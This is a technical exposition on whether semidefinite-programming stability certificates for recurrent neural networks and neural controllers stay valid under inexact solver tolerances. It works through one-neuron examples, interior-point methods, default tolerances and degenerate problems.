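# Numerical soundness of semidefinite-programming stability certificates for neural networks

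## What a matrix-inequality stability certificate claims

A stability certificate for a neural network is a small set of matrices that proves the network will settle down, whatever state it starts in. Control engineers have long used such certificates for linear systems, and researchers now build them for recurrent networks and for neural networks that control machines. A computer finds the matrices by semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation, and the proof requires that a certain symmetric matrix built from them has no negative eigenvalue. Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and stop when the answer is close enough, so the matrices they return satisfy this condition only approximately, and whether the proof is still valid depends on its exact assumptions.

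### Rest points and Lyapunov functions

The simplest recurrent network holds a list of n numbers, its state x, and at every time step replaces it with

x⁺ = φ(Wx).

Here W is an n×n matrix of trained weights, x⁺ is the state one step later, and φ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. If φ(0) = 0, the state x = 0 maps to itself, so it is a rest point. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system internally stable if the state tends to zero from every starting point. Simulation cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many starting points.

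The classical way around this is a Lyapunov function, a quantity V(x) that is positive everywhere except at the rest point and decreases at every step. The usual candidate is quadratic, V(x) = xᵀPx, with P a symmetric matrix. P is positive definite, written P ≻ 0, if xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x, and positive semidefinite, written P ⪰ 0, if xᵀPx is never negative. An eigenvalue of P is a number μ with Pv = μv for some nonzero vector v. P is positive definite exactly when all its eigenvalues are positive, and positive semidefinite exactly when none is negative. Its smallest eigenvalue is the smallest value of xᵀPx over vectors x of length one.

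Suppose V(x⁺) ≤ ρ²V(x) at every step, for some rate ρ below 1. Then after k steps V is at most ρ²ᵏ times its initial value. V(x) lies between |x|² times the smallest eigenvalue of P and |x|² times the largest, so the length of the state after k steps is at most ρᵏ times its initial length, times the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. P must be positive definite, not merely semidefinite, because with a zero eigenvalue the state could grow without bound along the corresponding eigenvector while V stayed at zero.

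### From the activation function to one matrix

For a linear network x⁺ = Wx, the decrease of V is already a matrix condition: ρ²P − WᵀPW ⪰ 0. The activation function spoils this. The standard remedy is to forget nearly everything about φ and keep only a bound on its slope:

0 ≤ (φ(a) − φ(b)) / (a − b) ≤ 1 for all a ≠ b.

The hyperbolic tangent and the ReLU, max(0, v), satisfy this bound. Setting b = 0 shows that φ(v) lies between 0 and v.

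Now write η = φ(Wx), and look at one neuron, with input vᵢ = (Wx)ᵢ and output ηᵢ. Because ηᵢ lies between 0 and vᵢ, the numbers ηᵢ and vᵢ − ηᵢ never have opposite signs, and their product is at least zero. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, prove the same inequality for a family of sigmoid-shaped activations. Multiply the product for each neuron by 2λᵢ, where λᵢ is any nonnegative number, and add over all neurons:

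2ηᵀΛ(Wx − η) ≥ 0.

The diagonal matrix Λ, with the λᵢ on its diagonal, is the multiplier. It brings the slope limits into the calculation.

The next state is η, so V(x⁺) = ηᵀPη. Add the nonnegative term to the quantity that ought to be negative:

V(x⁺) − ρ²V(x) + 2ηᵀΛ(Wx − η) = ηᵀPη − ρ²xᵀPx + 2ηᵀΛWx − 2ηᵀΛη.

The right-hand side is a quadratic expression in x and η together. If z is the vector that stacks x on top of η, it equals −zᵀFz, where F is the 2n×2n matrix (listed block row by block row)

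F = [[ρ²P, −WᵀΛ], [−ΛW, 2Λ − P]].

If F ⪰ 0, the right-hand side is never positive. Then V(x⁺) − ρ²V(x) ≤ −2ηᵀΛ(Wx − η) ≤ 0, so V shrinks by at least the factor ρ² per step, which completes the proof. The certificate consists of P, Λ and ρ, and anyone who has them can repeat the proof for the given W without knowing how they were found.

The multiplier Λ is needed because with Λ = 0 the lower right block of F would be −P, which is negative definite, and no choice of P could make F positive semidefinite. The condition F ⪰ 0 covers every pair (x, η), including pairs that no network with these weights could produce. For many of those impossible pairs the added term is negative, which relaxes the condition where it doesn't need to hold. Control theorists call this the S-procedure.

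A valid P and Λ prove stability, but their absence does not prove instability, because the argument assumes only that φ has the right slopes. For closely related continuous-time networks, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that certifying convergence directly for all activations in the slope class takes 2ⁿ matrix inequalities for n neurons, while the multiplier version needs one, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

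Gokhale and colleagues derive a stronger property, contraction, from the same matrix inequality as above, with the sign reversed and Q in place of Λ. The slope bound concerns differences, so the derivation is unchanged if x stands for the difference between two trajectories and η for the difference between their next states. The distance between any two trajectories of the network, measured in the norm that P defines, then shrinks by a factor ρ per step. Contraction also holds for networks with constant inputs or biases, whose rest point need not be zero, and with ρ < 1 it guarantees exactly one rest point.

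### One neuron

Take a single neuron with weight w = 0.9, and try P = Λ = 1 and ρ = 1. Then

F = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]].

The eigenvalues of F are 0.1, for the direction (1, 1), and 1.9, for the direction (1, −1). Both are positive, so the certificate is valid. The margin is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that must be positive definite, here 0.1. It measures how much error the certificate can tolerate. F remains positive semidefinite after adding any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between −0.1 and 0.1. For example, the certificate remains valid until the off-diagonal entries fall from −0.9 to −1.

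ρ = 1 alone shows only that V never grows, but the margin also implies that the state converges to zero. Since zᵀFz is at least 0.1 times the squared length of z, the derivation gives x² − (x⁺)² ≥ 0.1(x² + (x⁺)²), and hence |x⁺| ≤ 0.905|x|. Vahedi Noori and colleagues use the same argument in general form. Their theorem requires a strict inequality with no decay rate, and the proof uses a small part of the slack to show that the state converges to zero.

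Claiming a faster rate reduces the margin. With P and Λ still equal to 1, the margin falls to about 0.05 at ρ = 0.95 and to exactly zero at ρ = 0.9. No other choice of P and Λ would allow a smaller ρ, because the identity function is an admissible activation, and with it the state is multiplied by exactly 0.9 at each step. *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for a state estimator that contains a neural network, where a faster rate leaves less room for the multiplier when P is fixed.

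Margins also depend on scale. Doubling P and Λ doubles every entry of F and raises the margin to 0.2, but the certificate still proves the same thing. A margin of 10⁻⁶ could therefore be ample or far too small, depending on the magnitude of the matrix entries.

### The search as a semidefinite program

For a fixed network and a fixed ρ, the entries of F are linear in the unknown entries of P and Λ. In the one-neuron case,

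F = P·[[ρ², 0], [0, −1]] + Λ·[[0, −w], [−w, 2]].

A linear matrix inequality (LMI) is the requirement that a symmetric matrix of this sort, linear in some unknowns, be positive semidefinite or positive definite. Add a linear objective and the result is a semidefinite program (SDP). In its inequality form, with unknown numbers y₁, …, yₘ and given symmetric matrices F₀, …, Fₘ, it reads:

minimise c₁y₁ + … + cₘyₘ subject to F₀ + y₁F₁ + … + yₘFₘ ⪰ 0.

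For a network of 100 neurons, the unknowns are the 5,050 independent entries of P and the 100 diagonal entries of Λ, and F is a 200×200 matrix. The requirement that P be positive definite and the sign conditions on the λᵢ are added as further blocks of the same inequality. A normalisation such as P ⪰ I is also needed, because otherwise P = Λ = 0 would satisfy F ⪰ 0 without proving stability.

Roux (2025), in *Numerical Computations and Proofs*, a monograph on verifying aerospace software, uses the equality form. There the unknown is itself a positive semidefinite matrix Q, and the data are symmetric matrices C, A₁, …, Aₘ and numbers a₁, …, aₘ:

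minimise tr(CQ) subject to tr(AᵢQ) = aᵢ for i = 1, …, m, and Q ⪰ 0,

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. Each condition tr(AᵢQ) = aᵢ is just a linear equation between entries of Q.

The one-neuron problem shows how to convert one form to the other. Let Q stand for F at ρ = 1. Its entries are Q₁₁ = P, Q₁₂ = −0.9Λ and Q₂₂ = 2Λ − P, and eliminating P and Λ leaves a single equation, Q₁₁ + Q₂₂ + (2/0.9)Q₁₂ = 0. The certificate above satisfies it, since 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Fixing Q₁₁ = 1 sets the scale. The two forms describe the same problem in exact arithmetic, but they can fail differently when the answer is inexact. Q may be positive semidefinite but slightly violate the equation, or P and Λ may be acceptable values that give F a slightly negative eigenvalue.

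All of this assumes that the weights W are fixed. If they are unknown too, the product ΛW is no longer linear in the unknowns, so a designer has to change variables or train the network first and certify it afterwards.

### Other claims of the same form

Finding a P and a multiplier that make a matrix semidefinite can certify many properties besides the stability of a rest point. One family of certificates bounds how strongly a network can amplify a change in its input. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) gives conditions for contraction, and for bounds on the incremental gain from input sequences to output sequences, in terms of a positive definite P and a positive diagonal Λ. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) unrolls a recurrent network over a finite number of steps and computes an upper bound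 on its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a difference between two inputs. The squared bound is an unknown in the matrix inequality, and the solver minimizes it. On a simulated system of water tanks, the bounds were about 1% above the largest amplification found by experiment for short sequences and about 30% above it for long ones.

Another family of certificates uses invariant ellipsoids. If V never grows, a state that starts inside the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 stays there, and Roux uses this to bound the variables of control programs that run in an endless loop. La Bella and colleagues use ellipsoids because their global LMI often has no solution, for instance when a controller includes integral action. Their regional conditions guarantee convergence only from starting points within a given ellipsoid. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026)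 sharpens the multiplier with properties particular to the ReLU, which lets it certify recurrent networks that the general slope bound cannot certify.

Controllers in a feedback loop are the case with the most obvious practical stakes. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, prove a theorem that shows the form well. The machine under control, the plant, is linear: x⁺ = Aₚx + Bₚu, with measurement y = Cₚx. The controller reads y and solves the equation

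η = φ(Wη + Uy)

for a hidden vector η, then outputs u = Ky + Vη. An ordinary feedforward network is the special case in which W is strictly block triangular, so that solving the equation amounts to one pass through the layers. A general W allows loops among the hidden units, and then the equation might have no solution or several. The first premise of the theorem rules that out. Take the absolute value of every entry of W; the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix must be below 1.

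The second premise is the matrix inequality. Stack x and η into a vector s, let T be the matrix with x⁺ = Ts, and let X be the matrix that picks x out of s. The theorem requires a positive definite P, a nonnegative diagonal Λ and a rate ρ in [0, 1) such that

TᵀPT − ρ²XᵀPX + M_Λ ⪯ 0,

meaning that the negative of the left-hand side is positive semidefinite. M_Λ is the matrix of the slope term: for activations with slope in [0, 1], sᵀM_Λs equals 2ηᵀΛ(Wη + Uy − η), which is nonnegative for the same reason as before. The conclusion is that xᵀPx falls by at least ρ² per step from any starting point. Choosing the plant and controller so that x⁺ = η and η = φ(Wx) turns the left-hand side into −F, so the network at the start of the derivation is a special case.

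Calafiore and El Ghaoui also work a numerical example. The plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u is unstable on its own, and a controller with two hidden units in a loop steers it. The claim is an upper bound on a running cost, again expressed as an LMI with P and Λ. They report P = 1.3006 and both diagonal entries of Λ equal to 0.7749. After rounding to those four decimals, they checked the matrix in double precision and found a largest eigenvalue of −2.23 × 10⁻⁵. In the sign convention used above, that is a margin of 2.23 × 10⁻⁵, which is much smaller than the single neuron's 0.1 but still positive.

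### An exact premise

Calafiore and El Ghaoui point out that their guarantees do not depend on the optimiser that produced the controller. Nor does it matter whether P and Λ come from a solver, a grid search or a guess. The theorem requires the inequality to hold exactly, over the real numbers. Feasibility up to 10⁻⁸, roughly the accuracy Roux gives as typical for a solver's equality constraints, does not imply this, so it is not enough to apply the theorem.

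The single neuron shows why this matters. If w = 1 + 10⁻⁹ and P = Λ = ρ = 1 still, the smallest eigenvalue of F is −10⁻⁹, so a check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ accepts the certificate. But with a ReLU activation, every positive state grows by a factor of 1 + 10⁻⁹ at each step. It doubles after about 690 million steps, or about 80 days for a controller that updates every 10 milliseconds. No other choice of P or Λ could make the proof valid, because its conclusion is false. At w = 0.9, an error of 10⁻⁸ in F would be harmless because the margin there is ten million times larger than the error, but a solver that reports only "feasible" does not distinguish the two cases.

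## What an interior-point solver returns

A solver that reports "feasible" or "solved" has brought a few error measures below preset thresholds. Most solvers for semidefinite programs use a primal-dual interior-point method. The positive semidefinite matrices form a cone whose boundary consists of the matrices with a zero eigenvalue. If the problem has an objective, its optimum usually lies on this boundary. An interior-point method approaches the optimum from inside the cone and stops before reaching it.

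### The central path

The neuron with w = 0.9 gives a problem small enough to solve by hand. Fix Λ = 1 and ρ = 1, and ask for the smallest P that still gives a valid certificate:

minimise P subject to F = [[P, −0.9], [−0.9, 2 − P]] ⪰ 0.

The diagonal of F sums to 2, so F is positive semidefinite exactly when its determinant, 0.19 − (P − 1)², is nonnegative. This holds for P from 1 − √0.19 to 1 + √0.19, or about 0.564 to 1.436. The optimum is P = 1 − √0.19, where one eigenvalue of F is zero.

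To stay away from the boundary, the method adds a penalty −μ log det F to the objective, where μ is a positive number. The penalty grows without limit as F approaches a singular matrix. For each μ there is exactly one best P, and setting the derivative to zero gives

P(μ) = 1 + μ − √(μ² + 0.19).

These points form the central path. For large μ the path is near P = 1, the middle of the allowed range, and as μ shrinks it approaches the optimum. At μ = 0.1, P is 0.653 and the smallest eigenvalue of F is 0.035. At μ = 10⁻⁸ that eigenvalue is still positive, at about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

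The method is called primal-dual because it computes a second matrix Z that bounds how far P is from the optimum. If Z is positive semidefinite and Z₁₁ − Z₂₂ = 1, expanding tr(FZ) gives P = tr(FZ) + 1.8Z₁₂ − 2Z₂₂. The trace of a product of two positive semidefinite matrices is never negative, so 1.8Z₁₂ − 2Z₂₂ is a lower bound on every feasible P. The difference tr(FZ) is the duality gap. On the central path, Z = μF⁻¹, so the gap is 2μ.

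For larger problems there is no closed formula for the path, so the solver follows it approximately. As Roux describes, most solvers start from a matrix inside the cone that violates the linear equations, such as the identity. In each iteration the solver picks a smaller μ and looks for changes to both matrices that would make them satisfy their linear equations and FZ = μI. Because FZ = μI is nonlinear, Newton's method replaces it with a linear approximation and solves the resulting linear system. The solver then changes the matrices in the direction given by the solution, shortening the step if a full one would leave the cone. A step of length α leaves a fraction 1 − α of the residuals of the linear equations, so a full step (α = 1) would remove them.

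A log from SDPT3, a widely used Matlab solver, shows this. A user posted it in *What does this sentence mean?*, a thread on the forum of the modelling tool CVX. In iteration 14 the dual step length was 0.949, and the dual residual fell from 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, close to the predicted factor of 1 − 0.949 = 0.051. The gap went from 0.47 to 0.024 and then to 0.001. SDPT3 stopped after iteration 15, when the relative gap and both residuals were below 10⁻⁷. An absolute gap of 0.001 met that tolerance because SDPT3 divides the gap by roughly the sum of the absolute values of the primal and dual objectives, and the objective was about −10,110.

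Some solvers follow the path in a slightly enlarged problem. *Conic Optimization*, a chapter in the manual for the commercial solver MOSEK, describes a model with two extra nonnegative numbers, τ and κ, whose product must be zero at a solution. If τ is positive at the end, dividing the solver's final vectors by τ gives an approximate optimum. If κ is positive, the undivided vectors give an approximate proof that the problem or its dual has no solution. *Clarabel* (Goulart and Chen, 2026) describes a newer solver based on a related enlarged problem. An "infeasible" result from such a solver is therefore also approximate and does not prove that a network has no certificate.

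### Why there is no exact finish

In exact arithmetic, the simplex method can solve a linear program without error in finitely many steps. The feasible set is a polyhedron with finitely many vertices, and the method moves from one vertex to the next until it reaches an optimal one.

Semidefinite constraints can produce curved sets. For example, the matrix [[1 + a, b], [b, 1 − a]] is positive semidefinite exactly when a² + b² ≤ 1, which is a disc. Every point on the circle is the unique optimum for some linear objective, so there is no finite list of candidates to search, as there is in the simplex method. Roux gives this difference as the reason SDP solvers return only approximate solutions.

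The neuron's optimum, 1 − √0.19, is irrational, even though all the data in the problem are short decimals. A basic Newton step only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, so it turns fractions into other fractions. A solver working in exact fractions could therefore get arbitrarily close to the optimum but never reach it, and the fractions would grow longer at every step. Roux thinks early stopping probably causes much more of the inaccuracy than floating-point arithmetic does. He also thinks an exact solver, if one could be built at all, would be dramatically slower and would still not immediately give sound results.

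A stability proof does not need an optimum, though. Any P between 0.564 and 1.436 proves that the neuron's V never grows, and P = 1 is well inside that range. An approximate solution can be an exactly valid certificate if its errors are small enough compared with its distance from the cone's boundary.

### Error measures and default tolerances

The usual way to report these errors comes from a competition for SDP solvers run by DIMACS, a research centre for discrete mathematics and computer science. Mittelmann (2003), in *An independent benchmarking of SDP and SOCP solvers*, ran its ten entries on fifty problems. DIMACS asked entrants to report constraint violations, smallest eigenvalues and the duality gap. Solvers now commonly print six numbers. For a problem in equality form, with matrix Q, dual unknowns yᵢ and dual matrix Z, they are:

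| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Primal residual | Norm of the errors tr(AᵢQ) − aᵢ, divided by 1 + the largest \|aᵢ\| |
| Primal cone violation | How far the smallest eigenvalue of Q lies below zero |
| Dual residual | Norm of y₁A₁ + … + yₘAₘ + Z − C, divided by 1 + the largest entry of C in absolute value |
| Dual cone violation | How far the smallest eigenvalue of Z lies below zero |
| Relative gap | Difference between the two objective values, divided by 1 + their absolute values |
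| Relative complementarity | tr(QZ), divided by the same quantity |

Because of the divisions, an absolute error of 10⁻⁴ appears as 10⁻⁸ if the largest aᵢ is 10,000. The reported error also depends on the norm. DIMACS warned entrants that Matlab's standard norm function returns a matrix's largest singular value, which can be considerably smaller than its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The solver also computes these numbers in floating point, so Roux recomputes the residual from the returned matrix instead of trusting the printed value.

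Default thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. The values below come from MOSEK's *Parameters (alphabetical list sorted by type)*, Clarabel's *Solver Settings*, and CRAN's *Package 'scs'*, the manual for the R version of SCS. SCS uses a splitting method, which needs less computation per iteration than an interior-point method but is less accurate.

| Solver | Residuals | Relative gap | Declaring a problem infeasible |
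|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEK | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
| Clarabel | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| SCS | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |

The controller that Calafiore and El Ghaoui certified had a margin of 2.23 × 10⁻⁵. That is about two thousand times MOSEK's tolerance, but less than a quarter of SCS's.

Users do not always get the default accuracy. If MOSEK stalls before reaching its tolerances, it multiplies them all by 1,000 and tests again, and if the answer passes at 10⁻⁵ it still reports an optimal solution. Clarabel has a set of reduced-accuracy thresholds, 10⁻⁴ for feasibility and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the gap. Modelling tools also change the settings. Adamaszek (2019), in *setting mosek precision*, explains that CVX sets five of MOSEK's tolerances to 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ by default, and to 1.35 × 10⁻⁶ if the user asks for low precision. One of the five is the infeasibility tolerance, which CVX's default makes about 15,000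 times looser than MOSEK's own. PICOS, a Python tool, likewise replaces each solver's defaults with common values (*Numeric Tolerances*). Readers therefore can't tell how accurate a paper's matrices are from the solver's name alone.

Tightening the tolerances has limited benefit because, according to MOSEK, the defaults are already close to the best accuracy achievable on most practical problems. MOSEK's residuals and duality gap shrink at the same rate, so an interrupted run is very unlikely to leave a feasible solution to either the primal or the dual problem.

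### Four sources of error

Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, lists four causes of inaccuracy: inexact termination, failure of strict feasibility, ill-conditioning and rounding. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, give much the same list for SDP-based program verification. A single neuron can illustrate all of them. For any weight w, with ρ = 1,

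det F = (1 − w²)Λ² − (P − Λ)².

**Early termination** affects even the easy case w = 0.9. Suppose the solver minimises P and stops at μ = 10⁻⁸, where the smallest eigenvalue on the central path is 4 × 10⁻⁹. A residual of 10⁻⁸ is within tolerance but exceeds that eigenvalue, so the F rebuilt from the returned P may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. The cause here is that minimising P pushes the solution to the boundary.

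At w = 1, the problem is **not strictly feasible**. The determinant becomes −(P − Λ)², so P must equal Λ exactly, and F then has a zero eigenvalue whatever their common value. Valid certificates exist, but any error in P alone, however small, invalidates them, and tightening the tolerance does not change this. Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, shows that a proposed method for proving polynomial inequalities generally produces degenerate problems like this one. Facial reduction can sometimes repair them by restating the problem with smaller matrices.

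In an **ill-conditioned** problem, small changes in the data cause large changes in the solution. With w = 1 − 10⁻⁹ the problem is strictly feasible, but for Λ = 1 the admissible values of P lie within 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ of 1, and P = 1 has a margin of 10⁻⁹. Raising the weight by 2 × 10⁻⁹ makes the problem infeasible. One standard measure of conditioning compares the size of the data with the smallest change that makes the problem infeasible. Freund, Ordóñez and Toh (2005), in *Behavioral Measures and their Correlation with IPM Iteration Counts*, tested whether this measure and three others explain why some SDPs need more interior-point iterations.

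An exchange on the mailing list of the solver CSDP shows what happens near this limit. Borchers (2017), in *Scaling the problem to mitigate the solver "giving up"*, tried a user's problem on three solvers and concluded that it was "borderline feasible at best". SDPA stopped after four iterations with a relative dual infeasibility of about 10,000. SeDuMi's output, posted by Mittelmann (2017), showed a primal infeasibility of 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ and a complementarity measure of 1.81 × 10⁻². Borchers had recalled the primal infeasibility as about 10⁻² because he was thinking of the complementarity measure. He added that all the double-precision codes were having trouble reaching feasibility.

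**Rounding** introduces the smallest error in any single operation. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, but the Newton equations involve inverses of matrices that become nearly singular along the central path, and an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ can magnify an error of 10⁻¹⁶ to around 10⁻⁸. Rounding is visible in the SDPT3 log, where the primal residual rose from 2.5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ between iterations 13 and 14, although a step of length 0.974 should have removed nearly all of it.

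Computing with more digits reduces rounding errors but takes much longer. NEOS Server's *SPARSE SDPA* lists solving times for one benchmark problem of 3 seconds in double precision, 211 in quadruple and 2,002 in octuple. The extra digits let the solver follow the path further before rounding stops it, but the solver still stops at a positive μ.

### Equations and free variables

How much damage a residual does depends on what the certificate has to satisfy. Sum-of-squares (SOS) certificates are the harder case. They prove that a polynomial p is never negative by writing it as p = zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials and Q ⪰ 0. Roux uses the example

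p = 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴,

with z = (x₁², x₂², x₁x₂). Comparing coefficients gives five equations for the entries of Q, among them 2Q₁₂ + Q₃₃ = −1. The choice Q₁₂ = −3 and Q₃₃ = 5 satisfies this one and, with the other entries fixed by the remaining equations, makes Q positive semidefinite. Now suppose a solver returns a positive definite Q with 2Q₁₂ + Q₃₃ = −1 + 10⁻⁸ and the other equations exact. That matrix proves that p + 10⁻⁸x₁²x₂² is nonnegative, which is a statement about a different polynomial.

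The difference can be decisive. Lasserre and Magron (2018), in *In SDP Relaxations, Inaccurate Solvers Do Robust Optimization*, discuss the polynomial

f = x²y²(x² + y² − 1) + 1/27.

The polynomial f is never negative, but neither f nor f plus any constant is a sum of squares, so in exact arithmetic an SOS search for a lower bound on f should find nothing. But when the search allowed monomials up to degree 16, a double-precision solver returned a bound of about −10⁻⁴ and located the four minimisers of f to about four digits. Lasserre and Magron explain that f + ε(1 + x¹⁶ + y¹⁶) is a sum of squares when ε is small but not too small, and the tolerance on the equations lets the solver find a certificate for such a nearby polynomial. The returned bound is true, since the minimum of f is zero, but the returned matrix is not an SOS proof of it.

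A quadratic stability certificate has no coefficients to match, because the entries of P and Λ are free. While running, the solver keeps a separate positive definite matrix S that should equal F, but it finishes with a residual R = F − S. If we discard S and recompute F from P and Λ, the equation holds by construction and the error affects only the eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue of F is at least the smallest eigenvalue of S minus the largest absolute eigenvalue of R. DIMACS recommends the same substitution for codes that do not store the dual matrix.

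For a fixed network and a fixed ρ, this leaves only P ≻ 0, every λᵢ ≥ 0, and F ⪰ 0 to check. If the solver returns a multiplier entry of −10⁻¹⁰, one can set it to zero and rebuild F. An ordinary eigenvalue routine also makes rounding errors, so a proof needs a validated check, but only of inequalities.

### Two false loop invariants

Roux presents two cases from program verification in which the matrices looked valid but the conclusion was wrong. Both concern loop invariants, sets that contain every starting state of a program and that no pass through the loop can leave. Each set consists of the points where a polynomial p satisfies p ≥ 0, and an SOS search looks for the coefficients of p.

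One program starts anywhere in a disc of radius 1.5. Each pass replaces x₁ with x₁x₂, and then replaces x₂ with the negative of the new x₁. SDPT3 reported a solution with

p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5 × 10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴).

All the DIMACS errors were below 10⁻⁸, but Roux found runs of the program that leave the set. Another such run, simple enough to find with a pocket calculator, starts at (1.06, 1.06), inside the disc, where p ≈ 3.4. After three passes it reaches about (−1.594, 1.594), where p ≈ −2.4. Each later pass squares the size of each variable, so the state grows without bound.

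Scale is one possible explanation for how a residual of 10⁻⁸ can occur alongside a violation of 2.4. Multiplying p by a positive constant changes the absolute size of the errors but not the set p describes. If a solver finds a very small p and someone later rescales it to have constant term 1, the errors grow by the same factor as p.

The other invariant is a degree-six polynomial that Adjé, Garoche and Magron published in 2015 for a program that starts in a small box and applies one of two polynomial maps, depending on whether the state is inside the unit circle. Roux found points inside the proposed set that one pass of the program sends outside it. Those points need not be reachable from the starting box, so this failure is weaker than the one in the SDPT3 example, but it still invalidates the proof, which requires every point of the set to stay inside. Roux then proved a degree-eight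 invariant for the same program, so a valid certificate of this kind exists. The 2015 paper also prints most coefficients to four decimals, and this rounding alone can introduce errors of up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per coefficient, thousands of times a typical solver tolerance.

### A neuron just past the limit

The same failure can occur in a neural stability certificate. For the neuron with w = 1 + 10⁻⁹, a solver could return the invalid certificate P = Λ = ρ = 1, where F has an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁹. The solver's internal matrix could be S = F + 2 × 10⁻⁹I, which is positive definite. The residual of 2 × 10⁻⁹ is within a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, so the solver can report the problem as feasible.

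No other P and Λ would work, because the formula for det F gives a negative value for every positive P when w is above 1. Lowering ρ only makes F smaller. A solver working to a tolerance of 10⁻¹² could detect the problem here, but it would miss the problem in the same construction with w = 1 + 10⁻¹³.

Convergence to zero fails for the hyperbolic tangent as well as for the ReLU. A rest point of x⁺ = tanh(wx) satisfies x = tanh(wx), and for small x, tanh(wx) ≈ wx − (wx)³/3. The solutions are x = 0 and x² ≈ 3(w − 1), which gives two extra rest points near ±5.5 × 10⁻⁵. Every nonzero starting state converges to the extra rest point of the same sign.

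An offset of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ would be harmless in many machines, but with a ReLU the state grows without bound, and the same certificate is supposed to cover both activations. Simulation would be unlikely to reveal the error in the tanh network. Starting from x = 1, the state is still about 0.0012 and falling after a million steps, almost exactly as it would be with w = 1, where it does converge to zero.

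## Problems with no strictly feasible solution

A problem is strictly feasible if some solution makes the matrix positive definite, a requirement also known as Slater's condition. The neuron with w = 1 fails it at ρ = 1. Its matrix is

F = [[P, −Λ], [−Λ, 2Λ − P]],

and for z = (1, 1) the expression zᵀFz is zero for every P and Λ, so F is never positive definite. For the valid certificate P = Λ = 1, F is [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], with eigenvalues 0 and 2.

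The vector (1, 1) represents a state x = 1 with next state η = 1. This happens with both the identity activation and the ReLU, which leave every positive state unchanged. P = Λ = 1 proves that V never grows, and nothing stronger holds for the whole slope class because the class includes these two activations. The tanh network does converge to zero, because |tanh x| < |x| for every nonzero x, but slowly, with a state of magnitude about √(3/(2k)) after k steps. No P and Λ can prove this convergence, since the same proof would cover the ReLU.

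Suppose a solver returns Λ = 1 and P = 1 + 10⁻⁸. The smallest eigenvalue of F is then about −5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the certificate is invalid, but an ordinary double-precision eigenvalue routine makes larger errors than that. A solver that tolerates an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁸ may return a P that is off by 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The error in P is roughly the square root of the error the solver measures.

### Tiny changes in the data

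A two-neuron example shows how fragile such a problem is. Let W = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]], which rotates every vector without changing its length. If P and Λ are both the identity matrix and ρ = 1, then zᵀFz equals |η − Wx|². This is never negative, so the certificate is valid.

Neither 0.6 nor 0.8 has a finite binary expansion. The squares of the nearest double-precision numbers add up to about 1 + 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the stored matrix stretches every vector slightly. With the identity activation, the state therefore grows and no certificate exists at ρ = 1, even though the LMI is feasible for the exact matrix.

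*Perturbation Analysis of Singular Semidefinite Programs and Its Applications to Control Problems* (Sekiguchi and Waki, 2016) gives an SDP from H∞ control whose optimum jumps when one coefficient changes slightly, even though the problem stays feasible. The goal in H∞ control is to find the controller with the smallest worst-case amplification of disturbances. Multiplying the coefficient by 1 + 10⁻¹⁶, a change that rounding to double precision would erase, moves the optimum from √5 (about 2.236) to √2 (about 1.414).

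Sekiguchi and Waki solved both versions with about 300 significant digits. At a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, both versions gave 2.236. The altered problem gave 2.108 at 10⁻³⁰ and reached 1.414 only at 10⁻⁵⁰. The LMI in this example is strictly feasible, but the dual problem is not.

### Duality gaps and "fake" solutions

If an SDP and its dual are both strictly feasible, both have optimal solutions and their optimal values are equal. *Application of Facial Reduction to H_∞ State Feedback Control Problem* (Waki and Sebe, 2016) notes that the convergence theory for interior-point methods also requires strict feasibility of both problems. *Bad semidefinite programs* (Pataki, 2011) describes how, without it, the optimal values may differ or be unattained.

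The neuron with w = 1 has an unattained dual optimum. If we fix Λ = 1 and minimise P, the only feasible value is P = 1. The dual bound on P is 2Z₁₂ − 2Z₂₂, where Z is positive semidefinite and Z₁₁ − Z₂₂ = 1. For Z₂₂ = t, the best bound is 2√(t² + t) − 2t, or roughly 1 − 1/(4t) for large t. This approaches 1 as t grows but never reaches it, and a gap of 10⁻⁸ requires entries of about 25 million in Z. The problem also has no central path, because every feasible F is singular and log det F is therefore undefined.

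A gap that never closes is harder to notice. Zhu, Pataki and Tran-Dinh (2017), in *Sieve-SDP*, use a problem with a 3×3 unknown X:

minimise x₁₁ + x₂₂ subject to x₁₁ = 0, x₂₂ + 2x₁₃ = 1, X ⪰ 0.

A zero on the diagonal of a positive semidefinite matrix forces the rest of its row to be zero. So x₁₃ = 0, x₂₂ = 1, and the primal optimum is 1, while the dual optimum is 0.

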